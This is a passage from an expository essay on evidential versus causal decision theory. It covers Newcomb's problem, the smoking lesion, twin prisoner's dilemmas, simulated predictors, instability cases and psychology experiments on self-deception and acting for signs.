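| Smoking | Taking both boxes |
| The pleasure of smoking, worth 1,000 | The visible $1,000 |
| The lesion | Whatever the predictor detected that made her expect you to take both |
| Cancer | An empty box |
| Escaping cancer, worth 1,000,000 | The million |

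Suppose half of all people have the lesion, everyone with it gets cancer and nobody else does, and 90% of people with it smoke, compared with 10% of people without it. Then 90% of smokers get cancer and 10% of non-smokers do. The news value of smoking is 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 101,000, and that of refraining is 900,000. These are also the values of taking two boxes and one box when the predictor is 90% accurate. The threshold is the same too. Lewis's condition for declining a small good was that the difference between the two probabilities of the evil exceeds g/e. With accuracy R, the difference is R − (1 − R) and g/e is 0.001, so R must exceed 0.5005.

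Gibbard and Harper made the same comparison using King Solomon, for whom sending for another man's wife would be a sign that a revolt was coming. They held that a consistent agent must treat the cases alike. V and U depend only on probabilities and utilities, so someone who always maximises V will refrain from smoking and take one box, while someone who always maximises U will smoke and take both. Anyone who wants to smoke and take one box has to find a relevant difference between the cases.

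One possible difference is that a smoker can tell from her craving whether she probably has the lesion, whereas in Newcomb's problem you may have no such clue to what is in the box. Another possible difference is that a predictor, unlike a lesion, may model the agent's reasoning. This difference is central to functional decision theory (FDT).

The correlation may also seem more trustworthy in Newcomb's problem. Most smokers never ask themselves whether smoking is a sign of a lesion, so someone who does ask might doubt that the statistics apply to her. The predictor's record, by contrast, covers people who faced the same question as you. Leslie (1991) imagines a person who has faced the boxes 20,000 times, often choosing at the last moment and as randomly as he could. The predictor foresaw his choice every time. This person can hardly doubt that his next choice will be a sign of what is in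 the box. A causal decision theorist agrees that it will be a sign, but denies that this gives him a reason to leave the $1,000.

### Two prisoners who think alike

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if neither does. Suppose a prisoner who confesses serves five years if her partner also confesses and goes free if her partner stays silent. A prisoner who stays silent serves eight years if her partner confesses and one year if not. The prisoners can't communicate, and each cares only about her own sentence.

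In the twin version of the prisoner's dilemma, the two prisoners are so alike that each expects the other to decide the same way. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* puts the chance of a match at 80%, so confessing means an expected 0.8 × 5 = 4 years in prison, and silence means 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.4 years. Under EDT, each prisoner should stay silent. Under CDT, each should confess, because her silence can't make her partner silent.

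Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that the two problems are the same. Suppose each prisoner can take $1,000, and each gets $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves her $1,000. In Newcomb's problem, you get the million if and only if the predictor forecasts that you will leave your $1,000. Lewis thought that the forecast did not have to come before the choice, and that nobody actually had to make it. It is enough that someone could have predicted your choice from the result of some process that your choice doesn't affect. The best such process would be to put a replica of you in a replica of your situation and see what it does. A prisoner's partner is such a replica, though perhaps a poor one, and evidential and causal decision theory conflict as long as the average reliability is above 0.5005. Lewis concluded that it is rational to take the $1,000 in both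 problems.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, shows how little the two people need to have in common. In his version, Alice and Sue are embezzlers who have each arranged for the other to receive $1,000,000. Each can cancel the payment she arranged and send herself $1,000 instead. Suppose Alice has no idea whether people like her and Sue usually cooperate. Her own choice is then a small piece of evidence about what such people do. Under EDT she should cooperate if cooperating raises her credence that Sue will cooperate by more than 0.0005 and defecting lowers it by as much. Neal calculates that this holds unless what she knows about such people is equivalent to having watched about 1,000 of them choose and seen them split evenly.

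So EDT and CDT can conflict in cases involving strangers. But Neal doubts that Sue is much like Newcomb's predictor, because her choice predicts equally well what any other embezzler of her type would do.

### Why aren't the two-boxers rich?

If the predictor is 90% accurate, people who take one box average $900,000 and people who take both average $101,000. Someone who takes one box can therefore argue that taking both isn't the smarter choice, because people who do so end up with less money.

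Gibbard and Harper answered that if a good predictor rewards people for being irrational, irrational people will be richly rewarded. In a short 1981 paper on the question, Lewis said that the riches were reserved for the irrational. People who take both boxes almost never had a chance to choose the million, because it wasn't there. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares the choice to buying an airline ticket. Business-class passengers are richer on average than economy passengers, but buying a business-class ticket won't make you rich. People who took one box and found a million had, in effect, chosen $1,000,000 over $1,001,000.

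The comparison with passengers is not entirely fair to the evidentialist. A passenger knows her bank balance, so her choice of seat tells her nothing more about her wealth, and EDT gives her no reason to pay for business class. In Newcomb's problem you don't know what is in the opaque box, so your choice is evidence about it. Arif Ahmed, who defended EDT at length in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), thinks that one-boxers' riches do count in the theory's favour. He and Huw Price had argued in 2012 that one-boxing has the better average return, and money is all the agent wants in Newcomb's problem. In *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021), Ahmed argued more generally that people make better decisions if they consider what their acts reveal as well as what they cause. *Two-boxing is irrational* makes the related argument that once you expect to take both boxes, the only aim you can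 give for doing so is to get more than you would have got by taking one. A causal decision theorist will agree that this is her aim and see nothing wrong with it.

Which theory makes people richer depends on whom one compares. Frank Arntzenius described a case in 2008 in which followers of EDT predictably lose money. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each game, a perfect predictor tells Mary whether she will win her bet, but not which team will win. Whichever she is told, EDT favors the Red Sox, because she would win $2 instead of $1 or lose $1 instead of $2. So she always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game. Under CDT she could bet on the Yankees every time and gain an average of 70 cents.

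An evidentialist can reply that this comparison ignores what Mary knows when she bets. Those who bet on the Red Sox make more among bettors told they will win, and lose less among bettors told they will lose. The causalist argues similarly in Newcomb's problem that among people who face a full box, those who take both boxes make more. But Mary knows what the predictor announced, whereas nobody in Newcomb's problem knows what is in the box. Comparing winnings can't settle who is right, because an evidentialist thinks we should compare people who have the same evidence, and a causalist thinks we should compare people in the same circumstances.

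Ahmed also answers the charge that people who take one box could have done better. In his *Newcomb insurance* problem, the opaque box holds $100 or nothing, depending on the forecast, and the transparent box is empty. After choosing, the agent must bet on the forecast. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The four possible plans pay as follows:

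| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet "right" | 125 | −75 |
| Take one, bet "wrong" | 75 | 75 |
| Take both, bet "right" | 25 | 25 |
| Take both, bet "wrong" | 175 | −25 |

If the predictor is more than 75% accurate, a causal decision theorist who has chosen her boxes will bet that the forecast was right. But whatever the forecast was, she would have made $50 more by making the opposite choice of boxes and betting that the forecast was wrong. Ahmed concludes that "you could have done better" is no reason to prefer CDT, because it applies to causal decision theorists as well.

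### A predictor who could exist

Ahmed also thinks that no real person will ever face Newcomb's problem. Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, disagrees. The two theories conflict whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5005, and Neal thinks that someone with plenty of money and few scruples could reach that accuracy with ordinary statistics.

His predictor sorts people into groups, such as people born in North America who have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. Almost every habit varies between groups, so the tendency to take one box presumably does too. To find out how it varies, she tells a sample of people that they are facing a predictor of a certain accuracy, fakes the evidence for this and watches what they choose. If their choices don't allow that accuracy, she tries lower figures until she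 finds one she can achieve. After that, she can tell people her real accuracy.

If she always forecast the more common choice in each category, her accuracy would usually differ between people who take one box and people who take both. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. If she forecasts the more common choice, she is 73% accurate for people who take one box and 89% accurate for people who take both. If she instead forecasts one box for a random 14% of the first category and for everyone in the second, she is 77% accurate for both groups.

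You must also believe that this accuracy applies to you given everything you know about yourself. If you knew your category and how often she forecasts one box for people in it, you would know your chance of finding the million, and you would learn nothing more from your choice. She can avoid this by keeping the categories secret or by using traits that people don't know they have, such as gene variants.

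Private knowledge is harder to deal with. You might have an unusual background or think of a clever new argument, and so doubt that the predictor can foresee your choice. Neal models this with a trait that the predictor doesn't know about. In one example, the predictor is 70% accurate overall, but the 20% of people with the trait should expect a correct forecast only 56% of the time. Neal counts this as a departure from the strict problem, in which the figure should be the same for everyone. EDT still tells these people to take one box, because 56% is far above the 50.05% threshold.

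Neal thinks that if you knew exactly which influences connected your choice with the predictor's forecast, you would see that you should take both boxes, just as you should smoke whether or not you have the lesion. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians. The two groups differ in diet, religion, reading and much else, and some of these differences affect how people choose. The predictor might base her forecast on church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. Neal suspects that people who take one box do so because they can't picture all the possible connections.

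Ahmed would reject the step from the case where you know how the influences have affected you to the case where you don't. Your act is a sign of what is in the box only in the second case, so he regards them as different problems, which may have different answers. Neal's case for taking both boxes also begins with the judgement that one should smoke despite the lesion. Someone who accepts that judgement only because the smoker can notice her craving has no reason to extend it to the boxes. To close this gap, Neal describes a lesion that leads people to smoke by making them adopt a certain decision rule, without affecting their desires. Ahmed thinks this is absurd, since a realistic lesion would also have to cause smoking in people who had never heard of it.

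### One forecast for everyone

Neal's most useful example is a simpler problem in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. She finds out what share of a population would take one box. If more than half would, she puts a million in everyone's opaque box, and otherwise she leaves them all empty. You know the share is either 80% or 20%, and you think the two are equally likely.

If you regard yourself as typical, your own choice is evidence about the rest. By Bayes' theorem, your credence that most people take one box, given that you do, is:

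0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

So the choice is as good a sign as it would be with an individual predictor who was 80% accurate, and under EDT you should take one box. But one-boxers can no longer argue that they end up richer than two-boxers. If one person in the population finds a million, everyone does, so those who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one.

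An evidentialist can still look beyond a single population. Suppose the two kinds of population are equally common. Across all of them, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers average $201,000, because most one-boxers live in populations where the boxes are full. You don't know which kind of population you are in, so the evidentialist will say these averages are the ones that matter to you. This is Simpson's paradox again, as with the lesion. Neal's variant therefore doesn't refute EDT, but it shows that one-boxers can be richer on average even where taking one box makes nobody richer.

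Neal argues that voting is similar. Suppose that a referendum passes if more than half of all eligible people vote for it, and that you care only about your own interests. Your vote almost certainly won't decide the result, but it is a sign that people like you are voting, which under EDT may be a good enough reason to vote. In Neal's second example, you are tolerant and conscientious. Tolerance inclines people towards the liberal candidate, whom you support, and conscientiousness inclines them towards the conservative. You think your decision indicates what other conscientious people will do but not what anyone else will do. Under EDT you should stay at home, because your voting would be a sign of a high turnout for the other side. Neal finds this reasoning bizarre, and thinks it seems better in the first case only because its conclusion agrees with our moral intuitions.

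### When the predictor runs a copy of you

Many people are most tempted to take only one box when they imagine a predictor who is almost never wrong. Neal doubts that anyone could be right, say, 99.99% of the time by sorting people into categories. Someone's choice might depend on whether she remembers a particular thing or whether her pencil breaks. The predictor would have to scan her brain and simulate her thoughts in detail, along with the room she is sitting in, to foresee such things.

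Neal assumes functionalism, the view that whether a system has a mind depends on how it works, not what it is made of. If functionalism is true, the simulated person is conscious and can't tell that she is a simulation. So when you sit in front of the boxes, you may be the simulated person, whose choice determines what the predictor puts in the real box.

Suppose you give each possibility a probability of one half and want the real person to get the money. If you are the real person, taking one box costs her $1,000. If you are the simulation, taking one box gains her $1,000,000. The causal expected utility of taking one box, compared with taking both, is:

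0.5 × (−1,000) + 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 499,500

So under CDT you should take one box, as you should under EDT. With these payoffs, any probability above 1 in 1,001 that you are the simulation is enough.

If the predictor runs three imperfect simulations and goes by the majority, Neal finds that the best strategy is to take one box with a probability of about 99.98% and both boxes otherwise. This earns an average of eight cents more than always taking one box. He considers this gain enough to show that you and your simulations aren't a single person who must always choose alike.

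If Neal is right, near-perfect predictors give no support to EDT over CDT, because under both theories a person facing such a predictor should take one box. But an evidentialist can question several of his assumptions. A simulation might predict a choice well without being conscious, and Neal admits that nobody understands consciousness well enough to rule this out. The person would then know that she was real, and under CDT she should take both boxes however accurate the predictor was. The argument also assumes that the simulated person cares what happens to the real one. If she cares only about herself, her choice makes no difference to her when she is the simulation, and the two theories disagree as before. Neal thinks such indifference would be strange in someone who can't tell which of the two she is.

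He adds that a predictor could make an exact copy of an artificial intelligence on a digital computer and run the copy in advance, but he considers this a different problem from the one about human choosers.

### Choices that undermine themselves

Evidentialists have counterexamples of their own. In *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2007), Andy Egan described Paul, who can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Paul would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live with them than die. He is fairly sure that he isn't a psychopath and that only a psychopath would press the button.

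Suppose that a world without psychopaths is worth 10 to Paul, that dying is worth −90 and that leaving things as they are is worth 0. His credence that he is a psychopath is 5%, but it would be 95% if he learned that he was going to press. Then:

U(press) = 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5

V(press) = 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 90 = −85

Under CDT it seems he should press, and under EDT he should not. Most people side with EDT here. In another of Egan's cases, Mary is a good shot and is thinking of killing her rival, but she knows that most people who attempt murder have a lesion that spoils their aim. Egan thought that both theories were wrong, and that Newcomb's problem refuted EDT.

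Causal decision theorists such as Joyce reply that Paul must update his credences as he deliberates. As he becomes inclined to press, he gets evidence that he is a psychopath. If his credence reaches 95%, U(press) is also −85, so he changes his mind. But then his credence falls, and pressing looks attractive again. The two options are equally good when his credence is 10%, because 0.9 × 10 = 0.1 × 90. On this view, Paul should decide only when he reaches that balance, and it was a mistake to tell him to press based on his first thoughts. He is then no longer required to press, but pressing is still no worse than not pressing, and many people think it is clearly worse.

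Neither option is stable in *Death in Damascus*, a case Gibbard and Harper introduced. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or ride to Aleppo, but Death has already predicted where he will be and will be waiting there. Whichever city he decides on, he then has reason to think he would be safer in the other.

Suppose Death's predictions are 90% accurate, survival is worth 1,000 and the journey is worth −100. Under EDT, staying is worth 100 and riding is worth 0, so the traveller should stay. Under CDT, his options are equally good when his credence that Death will be in Damascus is 55%, but if he becomes more confident that he will choose one, the other becomes better. Gibbard and Harper accepted this instability and did not count it against their theory. Any traveller who trusts Death's predictions will expect to regret his choice. An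 evidentialist can answer that someone who is likely to die either way should at least avoid the journey.

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021), the computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer used the same kind of instability to build a moneymaking scheme. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one of them or neither. The seller has already predicted the buyer's choice with 75% accuracy and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. She can't have expected him to buy both, so at least one box contains $3. The buyer's credences that the two boxes are full must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of the boxes must have a credence of one half or more. Under CDT, that box is worth at least $1.50 to him, so he should buy it. But whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of containing $3, so he gets back an average of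 75 cents for his dollar, which is why he should buy nothing under EDT.

A causalist can reply that the buyer should toss a coin. If the seller can't predict how it lands, the buyer will find $3 at least half the time and gain at least 50 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer's scheme therefore requires a buyer who can't randomise unpredictably. Neal thinks this may be unrealistic. A causal decision theorist who keeps changing her mind is in effect randomising, because her final choice depends on exactly when she stops. Neal argues from this that nobody could stage the *Newcomb insurance* problem without simulating the agent's thoughts. He suspects that the same may be true of the seller's offer, but he hasn't shown it.

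Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a version in which the buyer is certain to lose money. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer expects that on Tuesday he will buy a box and lose an average of 25 cents, so under CDT he should pay. He loses the 20 cents, although he could have kept his money by refusing both offers.

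The causalist can say that on Monday the buyer can't control what he will do on Tuesday, so paying is the best he can do. She can also point out that followers of EDT will pay to protect themselves from their own later choices. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a case in which Newcomb's predictor threatens to show you what is in the opaque box unless you pay her £100,000. If you saw the contents, your choice would no longer be a sign of them, so under EDT you would take both boxes. If the predictor is 95% accurate, you would expect to get only £51,000 that way. If you pay and don't look, you will take one box and expect £850,000 after the payment. So under EDT you should pay £100,000 to avoid learning what is in the box, even though learning it wouldn't change the contents.

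## Do people choose acts for what they indicate?

People do sometimes choose an act because it would be a good sign, even when they know it can't cause what it indicates. They seem to do so most readily when they can avoid noticing why they are doing it. When they think explicitly about what causes what, they tend to choose as a causal decision theorist would. The evidence comes mainly from a few psychology experiments.

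### Cheating on a medical test

*Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (Quattrone and Tversky, 1984) reports an experiment on 38 undergraduates. According to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), the students believed the study was about the psychology and medicine of athletics. Each student put a forearm into circulating cold water and kept it there until the pain became intolerable. The experimenters then told the students that some people are born with a heart condition that shortens their lives, and that doctors can detect it by how exercise changes a person's tolerance of cold. They told some students that tolerance rises after exercise in people with healthy hearts, and told the others that it falls. After a minute on an exercise bike, everyone repeated the cold-water test.

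This case has the same structure as the smoking lesion, with a painful test in place of smoking. A person's type of heart supposedly affects both how long they live and how well they tolerate cold. Keeping an arm in the water for longer might therefore be a sign of a long life, but it can't change which type of heart someone has. Under CDT, a student who cares only about her health and comfort has no reason to change how long she keeps her arm in the water.

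Most of the students changed their tolerance in whichever direction they had heard was healthy. Because the two groups moved in opposite directions, neither the exercise nor practice with cold water can explain the result. The students who held out longer are more like someone who gives up smoking because of the lesion, since they endured extra pain for a good sign. Those who took their arms out sooner got their good sign with less pain. Some students may have felt the cold differently because they hoped for a particular result, in which case they didn't choose the change.

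Afterwards, most students denied that they had tried to influence the result. Exploring Your Mind's *Quattrone and Tversky's Experiment on Self-Deception* (2020), a popular account, reports that 29 of the 38 denied it and that about 60% of these concluded that their hearts were healthy. According to the Stanford University News Service, the few who admitted trying were less confident in the diagnosis. It quotes Tversky as calling denial "an essential step" towards believing that one is in better health.

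Some invented figures show why denial matters. Suppose that half of all people have a healthy heart, and that when nobody is trying to affect the test, tolerance rises in 80% of people with healthy hearts and 20% of the rest. A student whose tolerance rises should then be 80% confident that her heart is healthy. But suppose that 90% of people can hold out longer if they try, whichever heart they have. Once she knows that she was trying, her credence should go back to 50%:

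0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.5

So a student who followed EDT and was fully aware of her motive would have no reason to endure the extra pain either. The experiment shows that people will act to produce a good sign, but the students who took the sign as good news had apparently overlooked part of their evidence, and EDT requires people to use all of it.

### How can someone fail to notice that she is trying?

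Quattrone and Tversky thought that many of the students who denied trying to change their tolerance also believed, at some level, that they had tried. They thought the students were unaware of this contradictory belief because they wanted to accept the diagnosis.

The philosopher Alfred Mele, in *Real Self-Deception* (1998), thinks one of these beliefs is unnecessary. He grants that many students were trying and that most of the denials were sincere. He argues that we can explain what they did by assuming only that they wanted a healthy heart and believed that a change in tolerance would be evidence of one. He compares them to Ann, who enrols in law school because she wants her parents' love but believes she is going only because she wants to be a lawyer. She has no hidden belief to the contrary. Quattrone and Tversky had suggested that the students' mistake was easy to make because most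 people think they can't control their pain threshold, so it wouldn't occur to them that they had changed it on purpose.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, reply that Mele expects ordinary motivation to explain too much. A desire for good news can easily make someone interpret evidence too favorably. But these students manufactured the evidence, which they could do only if something in them registered the difference between how long they would naturally have held out and how long they needed to.

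Mijović-Prelec and Prelec therefore divide a person into one mechanism that selects actions and another that interprets them. The second has no direct access to the traits that influence the first, so it learns about them from what the person does. If θ is the hidden trait and x is the act, they write the total utility of the act as:

V(x, θ) = u(x, θ) + λ Σ v(θ′) · P(θ′ | x), summing over the possible values θ′ of the trait

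The first term is the ordinary utility of the act, such as the pain of the water. In the second, v is how pleasant or unpleasant it would be to discover each possible value of the trait, and λ is the weight the person gives to such discoveries. They call the change in this second sum "diagnostic utility".

Suppose λ is 1, discovering a healthy heart is worth 100, discovering an unhealthy one is worth 0, and the extra pain of holding out longer takes away 10. If the student takes the test at face value, using the same figures as before, she is 80% confident that she is healthy if she holds out and 20% confident if she doesn't. Holding out is worth 80 − 10 = 70, and not holding out is worth 20. If she knows that she is forcing the result, she learns nothing by holding out and suffers the extra pain for no benefit. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec think that people are often between these two cases.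 They also allow that someone might hold out while fully aware that she is forcing the result, as a kind of ritual that never convinces her.

The formula resembles Jeffrey's, because it also uses probabilities conditional on the act. But Jeffrey's V includes the value of actually being healthy, while v measures the relief or anxiety of finding out, which is an effect of the act. A causal decision theorist could therefore approve of holding out, provided the relief was worth the pain and the student could manage to believe the result. Lewis excluded this possibility from his examples by assuming that the feelings produced by news didn't matter much. An experimenter can't make students stop caring about how they feel, so we can't tell from their behaviour in the water whether they were following EDT or seeking peace of mind.

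### Voting as a sign

In their second experiment, Quattrone and Tversky asked 315 undergraduates to imagine an election and say whether they would vote. Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a set of student notes on the paper, gives the details. Each student imagined supporting one of two parties. Each party had 4 million supporters, and another 4 million voters were independent. Some students read that supporters of both parties would turn out at equal rates, so the independents would decide the election. Others read that the independents would split evenly, so the party that got more of its supporters to vote would win.

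A student's vote adds one to her party's total whether independents or turnout decides the election. If independents decide it, her vote is no evidence of who will win, because even if people like her are turning out in large numbers, so are the other party's supporters. If turnout decides it, her vote is a sign that her side is turning out, and so that it will win. More students said they would vote when they had read that turnout would decide the election.

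The result fits EDT, and it resembles Neal's example of a voter who goes to the polls because people like her will probably do the same. But Quattrone and Tversky called it the "voter's illusion" because they thought people might imagine that they could induce others to vote. According to the notes, students who read that turnout would decide the election were also more likely to think that their decision would affect other supporters of the party. If they believed that, they were applying the causal rule to a false belief about causes. An evidential voter knows that her vote won't bring anyone else to the polls, but she votes because doing so is a sign that people like her will vote too.

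Another objection in the notes is that people may not act in a real election as they say they would in an imaginary one. This is a fair criticism, especially since saying you would vote takes no effort, whereas holding your arm in cold water hurts.

### Cooperating only in the dark

Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, gave people prisoner's dilemmas in which they could compete (the equivalent of confessing) or cooperate (the equivalent of staying silent). Many people competed when they knew the other player's choice, whether that player had competed or cooperated, but cooperated when they didn't know it.

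This violates Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that if you would choose an act after learning that something is true, and also after learning that it is false, you should choose it when you don't know. Simple kindness doesn't explain the pattern very well, because a kind player would have at least as much reason to cooperate with someone she knew had already cooperated.

An evidential decision theorist can easily explain this pattern. While a prisoner doesn't know what a like-minded partner has done, her own silence is a sign of her partner's silence. Once she knows, her choice is no longer evidence about what her partner did, and under EDT she should confess, because confessing shortens her sentence either way. So she should cooperate only while she doesn't know, as many of the players did.

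Shafir and Tversky's less flattering explanation was that people who face uncertainty often fail to consider each possibility in turn. A player who knows the other's move has only two outcomes to compare and can see that competing is better, but a player who doesn't know it may never make that comparison for either possible move. Similarly, they thought that someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem may not have asked what she would do if she knew the box was full, and what she would do if she knew it was empty.

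One way to separate the two explanations is to have people make these comparisons before they choose. An evidential player should not change her mind, because thinking about what she would do if she knew the other's move doesn't tell her what the move is. A companion paper, *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Shafir, 1992), found that people obey the sure-thing principle once they are aware of their preferences given each outcome. This favours the explanation that people hadn't thought things through, at least for the choices studied in that paper. It is weaker evidence about Newcomb's problem, since many philosophers have considered both states of the box at length and still take only one box.

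### Telling people about the causes

None of these experiments varied the causes while keeping the statistics the same, which is the most direct way to test whether people rely on causes or statistics. Schwarz's exam example shows how this could work. Studying helps the student pass in one version and only her aptitude does in the other, but the percentages are identical, so anyone who relies on the statistics alone should give her the same advice in both.

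The psychologists Steven Sloman and York Hagmayer expected people to notice the difference. In *The causal psycho-logic of choice* (2006), they proposed that people make deliberate decisions by imagining interventions in a simplified causal model. If the student thinks of her own choice in this way, she won't treat it as evidence that she has the aptitude.

Hagmayer and Sloman (2009), in *Decision Makers Conceive of Their Choices as Interventions*, tested the proposal in four experiments. In the first two, participants chose on the basis of the causal structure behind a scenario rather than the statistical relation between acts and outcomes. In the other two, they treated choices and interventions similarly. These results are evidence against the idea that people naturally follow EDT and need philosophers to teach them about common causes. The results don't show that people always reason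 causally, and Hagmayer and Sloman discuss self-deception as a case where causal reasoning about a choice goes wrong.

Their results are easier to reconcile with the cold-water study if people can regard the same act as either an intervention or an observation. Someone choosing between two clearly described options can hardly miss that she is intervening. Someone deciding whether the pain has become intolerable can hold out for a few more seconds and regard the extra time as something she has found out about her body. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, tested this idea in four experiments in which people tracked dots. They found self-deception only when the feedback was vague enough for people to regard their own actions either way. *The Body Knows What the Mind Does Not*, a later paper on the bodily signs of lying, tentatively suggests that uncertain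 feedback may have helped participants convince themselves that they had performed well.

The cold-water experiment had only 38 students, and no direct replication seems to have been published, so there is reason for caution about its result. But other researchers have found similar behaviour with different tasks. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec had people repeatedly judge their own performance in a contest. These judgements could affect how likely people thought they were to win, but not how well they had done. Financial incentives changed how much the participants deceived themselves, and those who deceived themselves moderately were the most confident. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec also describe unpublished work by Ravi Dhar and Klaus Wertenbroch, in which shoppers would pay relatively more for something virtuous, such as apples, when the alternatives included cookies. Choosing an apple is a sign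 of self-control when the alternative is a cookie, but not when it is organic pasta.

### Does it matter what people do?

Even if most people acted on signs, they wouldn't necessarily be right to. People make mistakes in logic and arithmetic, and nobody revises arithmetic as a result. But when people persistently depart from a rule, the rule may be wrong. Stanovich and West (1999) examine why models of how people reason sometimes differ from models of how they should reason.

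One reasonable test of a choice is whether people would still make it once they understood what they were doing. The choices in these experiments seem to do badly on this test. The students who admitted influencing their test had less faith in it, and people stop violating the sure-thing principle when they see what they would prefer in each case. A causal decision theorist might conclude that people act on signs out of confusion and stop when they think clearly.

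An evidentialist should accept only part of this. A student who realises that she has been forcing the result learns that her tolerance is a worse sign than she thought. Under EDT, that is a reason to stop, so her change of mind is not evidence for CDT. To test EDT, we would need people who understand their own motives, know that their act has no effect on the outcome, care about that outcome and not just about feeling reassured, and still have good reason to treat the act as a sign. Most participants in the cold-water study failed at least the first condition.

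The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy denies that people who act on signs are deceiving themselves. At a Stanford colloquium on self-deception in 1993, he argued that there are two forms of rationality, acting to bring about future benefits and acting to obtain evidence of one's salvation. His example came from the sociologist Max Weber. Calvinists believed that God had already decided whether to save them, so good works couldn't earn them salvation, but they found it essential to do them as a sign that God had chosen them. Tversky and Quattrone had suggested in 1985 that a Calvinist might be more motivated than a Catholic, because to a Calvinist one sinful deed could be enough to show that he was not chosen, whereas a Catholic could go to confession.

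## Does an agent that knows its own motives still see the correlation?

The students in the cold-water experiment trusted their good sign less once they admitted they had tried to produce it. Defenders of EDT make a similar point about the smoking lesion. If an agent knows the motive through which the lesion works on her, smoking gives her no further evidence about whether she has the lesion, so under EDT she should smoke. This argument, called the tickle defence, works well when the hidden cause acts through a desire she can feel, but it is weaker when she knows herself only roughly or when the cause affects how she reasons. It can also make EDT recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which some evidentialists do not want.

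### From the lesion to the craving

A lesion can make a deliberating agent smoke only by affecting something that goes into her decision. The obvious candidate is how much she wants a cigarette, which she can notice before she decides. Smoking was a sign of the lesion only because it was a sign of this desire, so once she has noticed the desire, smoking would give her no further evidence of the lesion.

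According to Khan, the name comes from a thought experiment in which someone feels a tickle in his little finger exactly when the predictor has put the million in the opaque box. He can tell from his finger what is in the box, so he learns nothing about it from his choice.

To see this in numbers, suppose again that 20% of people have the lesion, and that it affects smoking only through a craving, which 90% of people with the lesion feel and 10% of other people feel. Suppose also that three quarters of those who feel the craving smoke, and a tenth of those who don't, whether or not they have the lesion. A typical group of 1,000 people then looks like this:

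| | People | With the lesion | Share who get cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craving, smoke | 195 | 135 | 68.8% |
| Craving, don't smoke | 65 | 45 | 68.8% |
| No craving, smoke | 74 | 2 | 3.6% |
| No craving, don't smoke | 666 | 18 | 3.6% |

In the whole group, about 51% of smokers get cancer and about 9% of non-smokers do. An agent who knows only these totals should refrain under EDT, since refraining has a news value of about 906,000 and smoking about 492,000. But among people who feel the craving, smokers and non-smokers get cancer equally often. The craving screens off smoking from the lesion. An agent who has noticed her craving should therefore calculate:

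V(smoke | craving) = 1,000 + (1 − 0.6885) × 1,000,000 ≈ 312,500

V(refrain | craving) = (1 − 0.6885) × 1,000,000 ≈ 311,500

The value of smoking is exactly 1,000 higher than the value of not smoking, the same margin as under CDT. If she finds that she has no craving, both values are much higher, but the difference is still 1,000, provided that she would enjoy smoking as much.

Noticing the craving raises her credence that she will get cancer from about 21% to 69%. But she notices it before she chooses, and refraining doesn't remove that evidence.

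### Eells and the metatickle

Some common causes may not produce anything as obvious as a craving. Ellery Eells argued in 1981 and 1982 that a rational agent doesn't need a craving, because she always has beliefs and desires. As Huttegger (2023) explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Eells assumed that a common cause can lead a rational agent to an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. He also assumed that the agent believes this about herself.

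Let T be a full description of her beliefs and desires, which philosophers call a metatickle. Let A be the act, C the common cause and S the state she cares about, such as having cancer or facing an empty box. If C affects her act only through her beliefs and desires, then:

P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not C)

Given T, she is equally likely to do A with or without the common cause. Probabilistic independence runs in both directions, so her act is no evidence about the cause either:

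P(C | T & A) = P(C | T & not A)

If the act was a sign of S only because it was a sign of C, it follows that:

P(S | T & A) = P(S | T)

An agent who knows T therefore gives S the same probability whatever she does, and V and U recommend the same act. She doesn't have to find out whether she has the lesion, or even what the common cause is. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor must have based the forecast on something about the agent that leads to the agent's choice. If it leads to her choice through beliefs and desires she knows about, she should take both boxes under EDT.

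According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Terry Horgan and Huw Price made similar points in the 1980s. Paul Horwich rejected the argument. He thought that someone might know her beliefs and desires but not how they produce her choices. If she doubts that she maximises expected utility, she can still learn something about herself from her choice, and so about the forecast.

Price later developed a different way to reconcile the two theories, related to an idea of the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Ramsey held that a person's present choice can be a sign of the past to other people, or to herself later, but not to her while she is choosing. If he was right, the smoker doesn't need a craving to screen off her act, because she shouldn't treat the act as evidence about the lesion while she is choosing. It is hard to see how this could apply to someone who has watched a predictor foresee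 20,000 of his choices, because he seems to have excellent evidence that his next choice will match a forecast already made.

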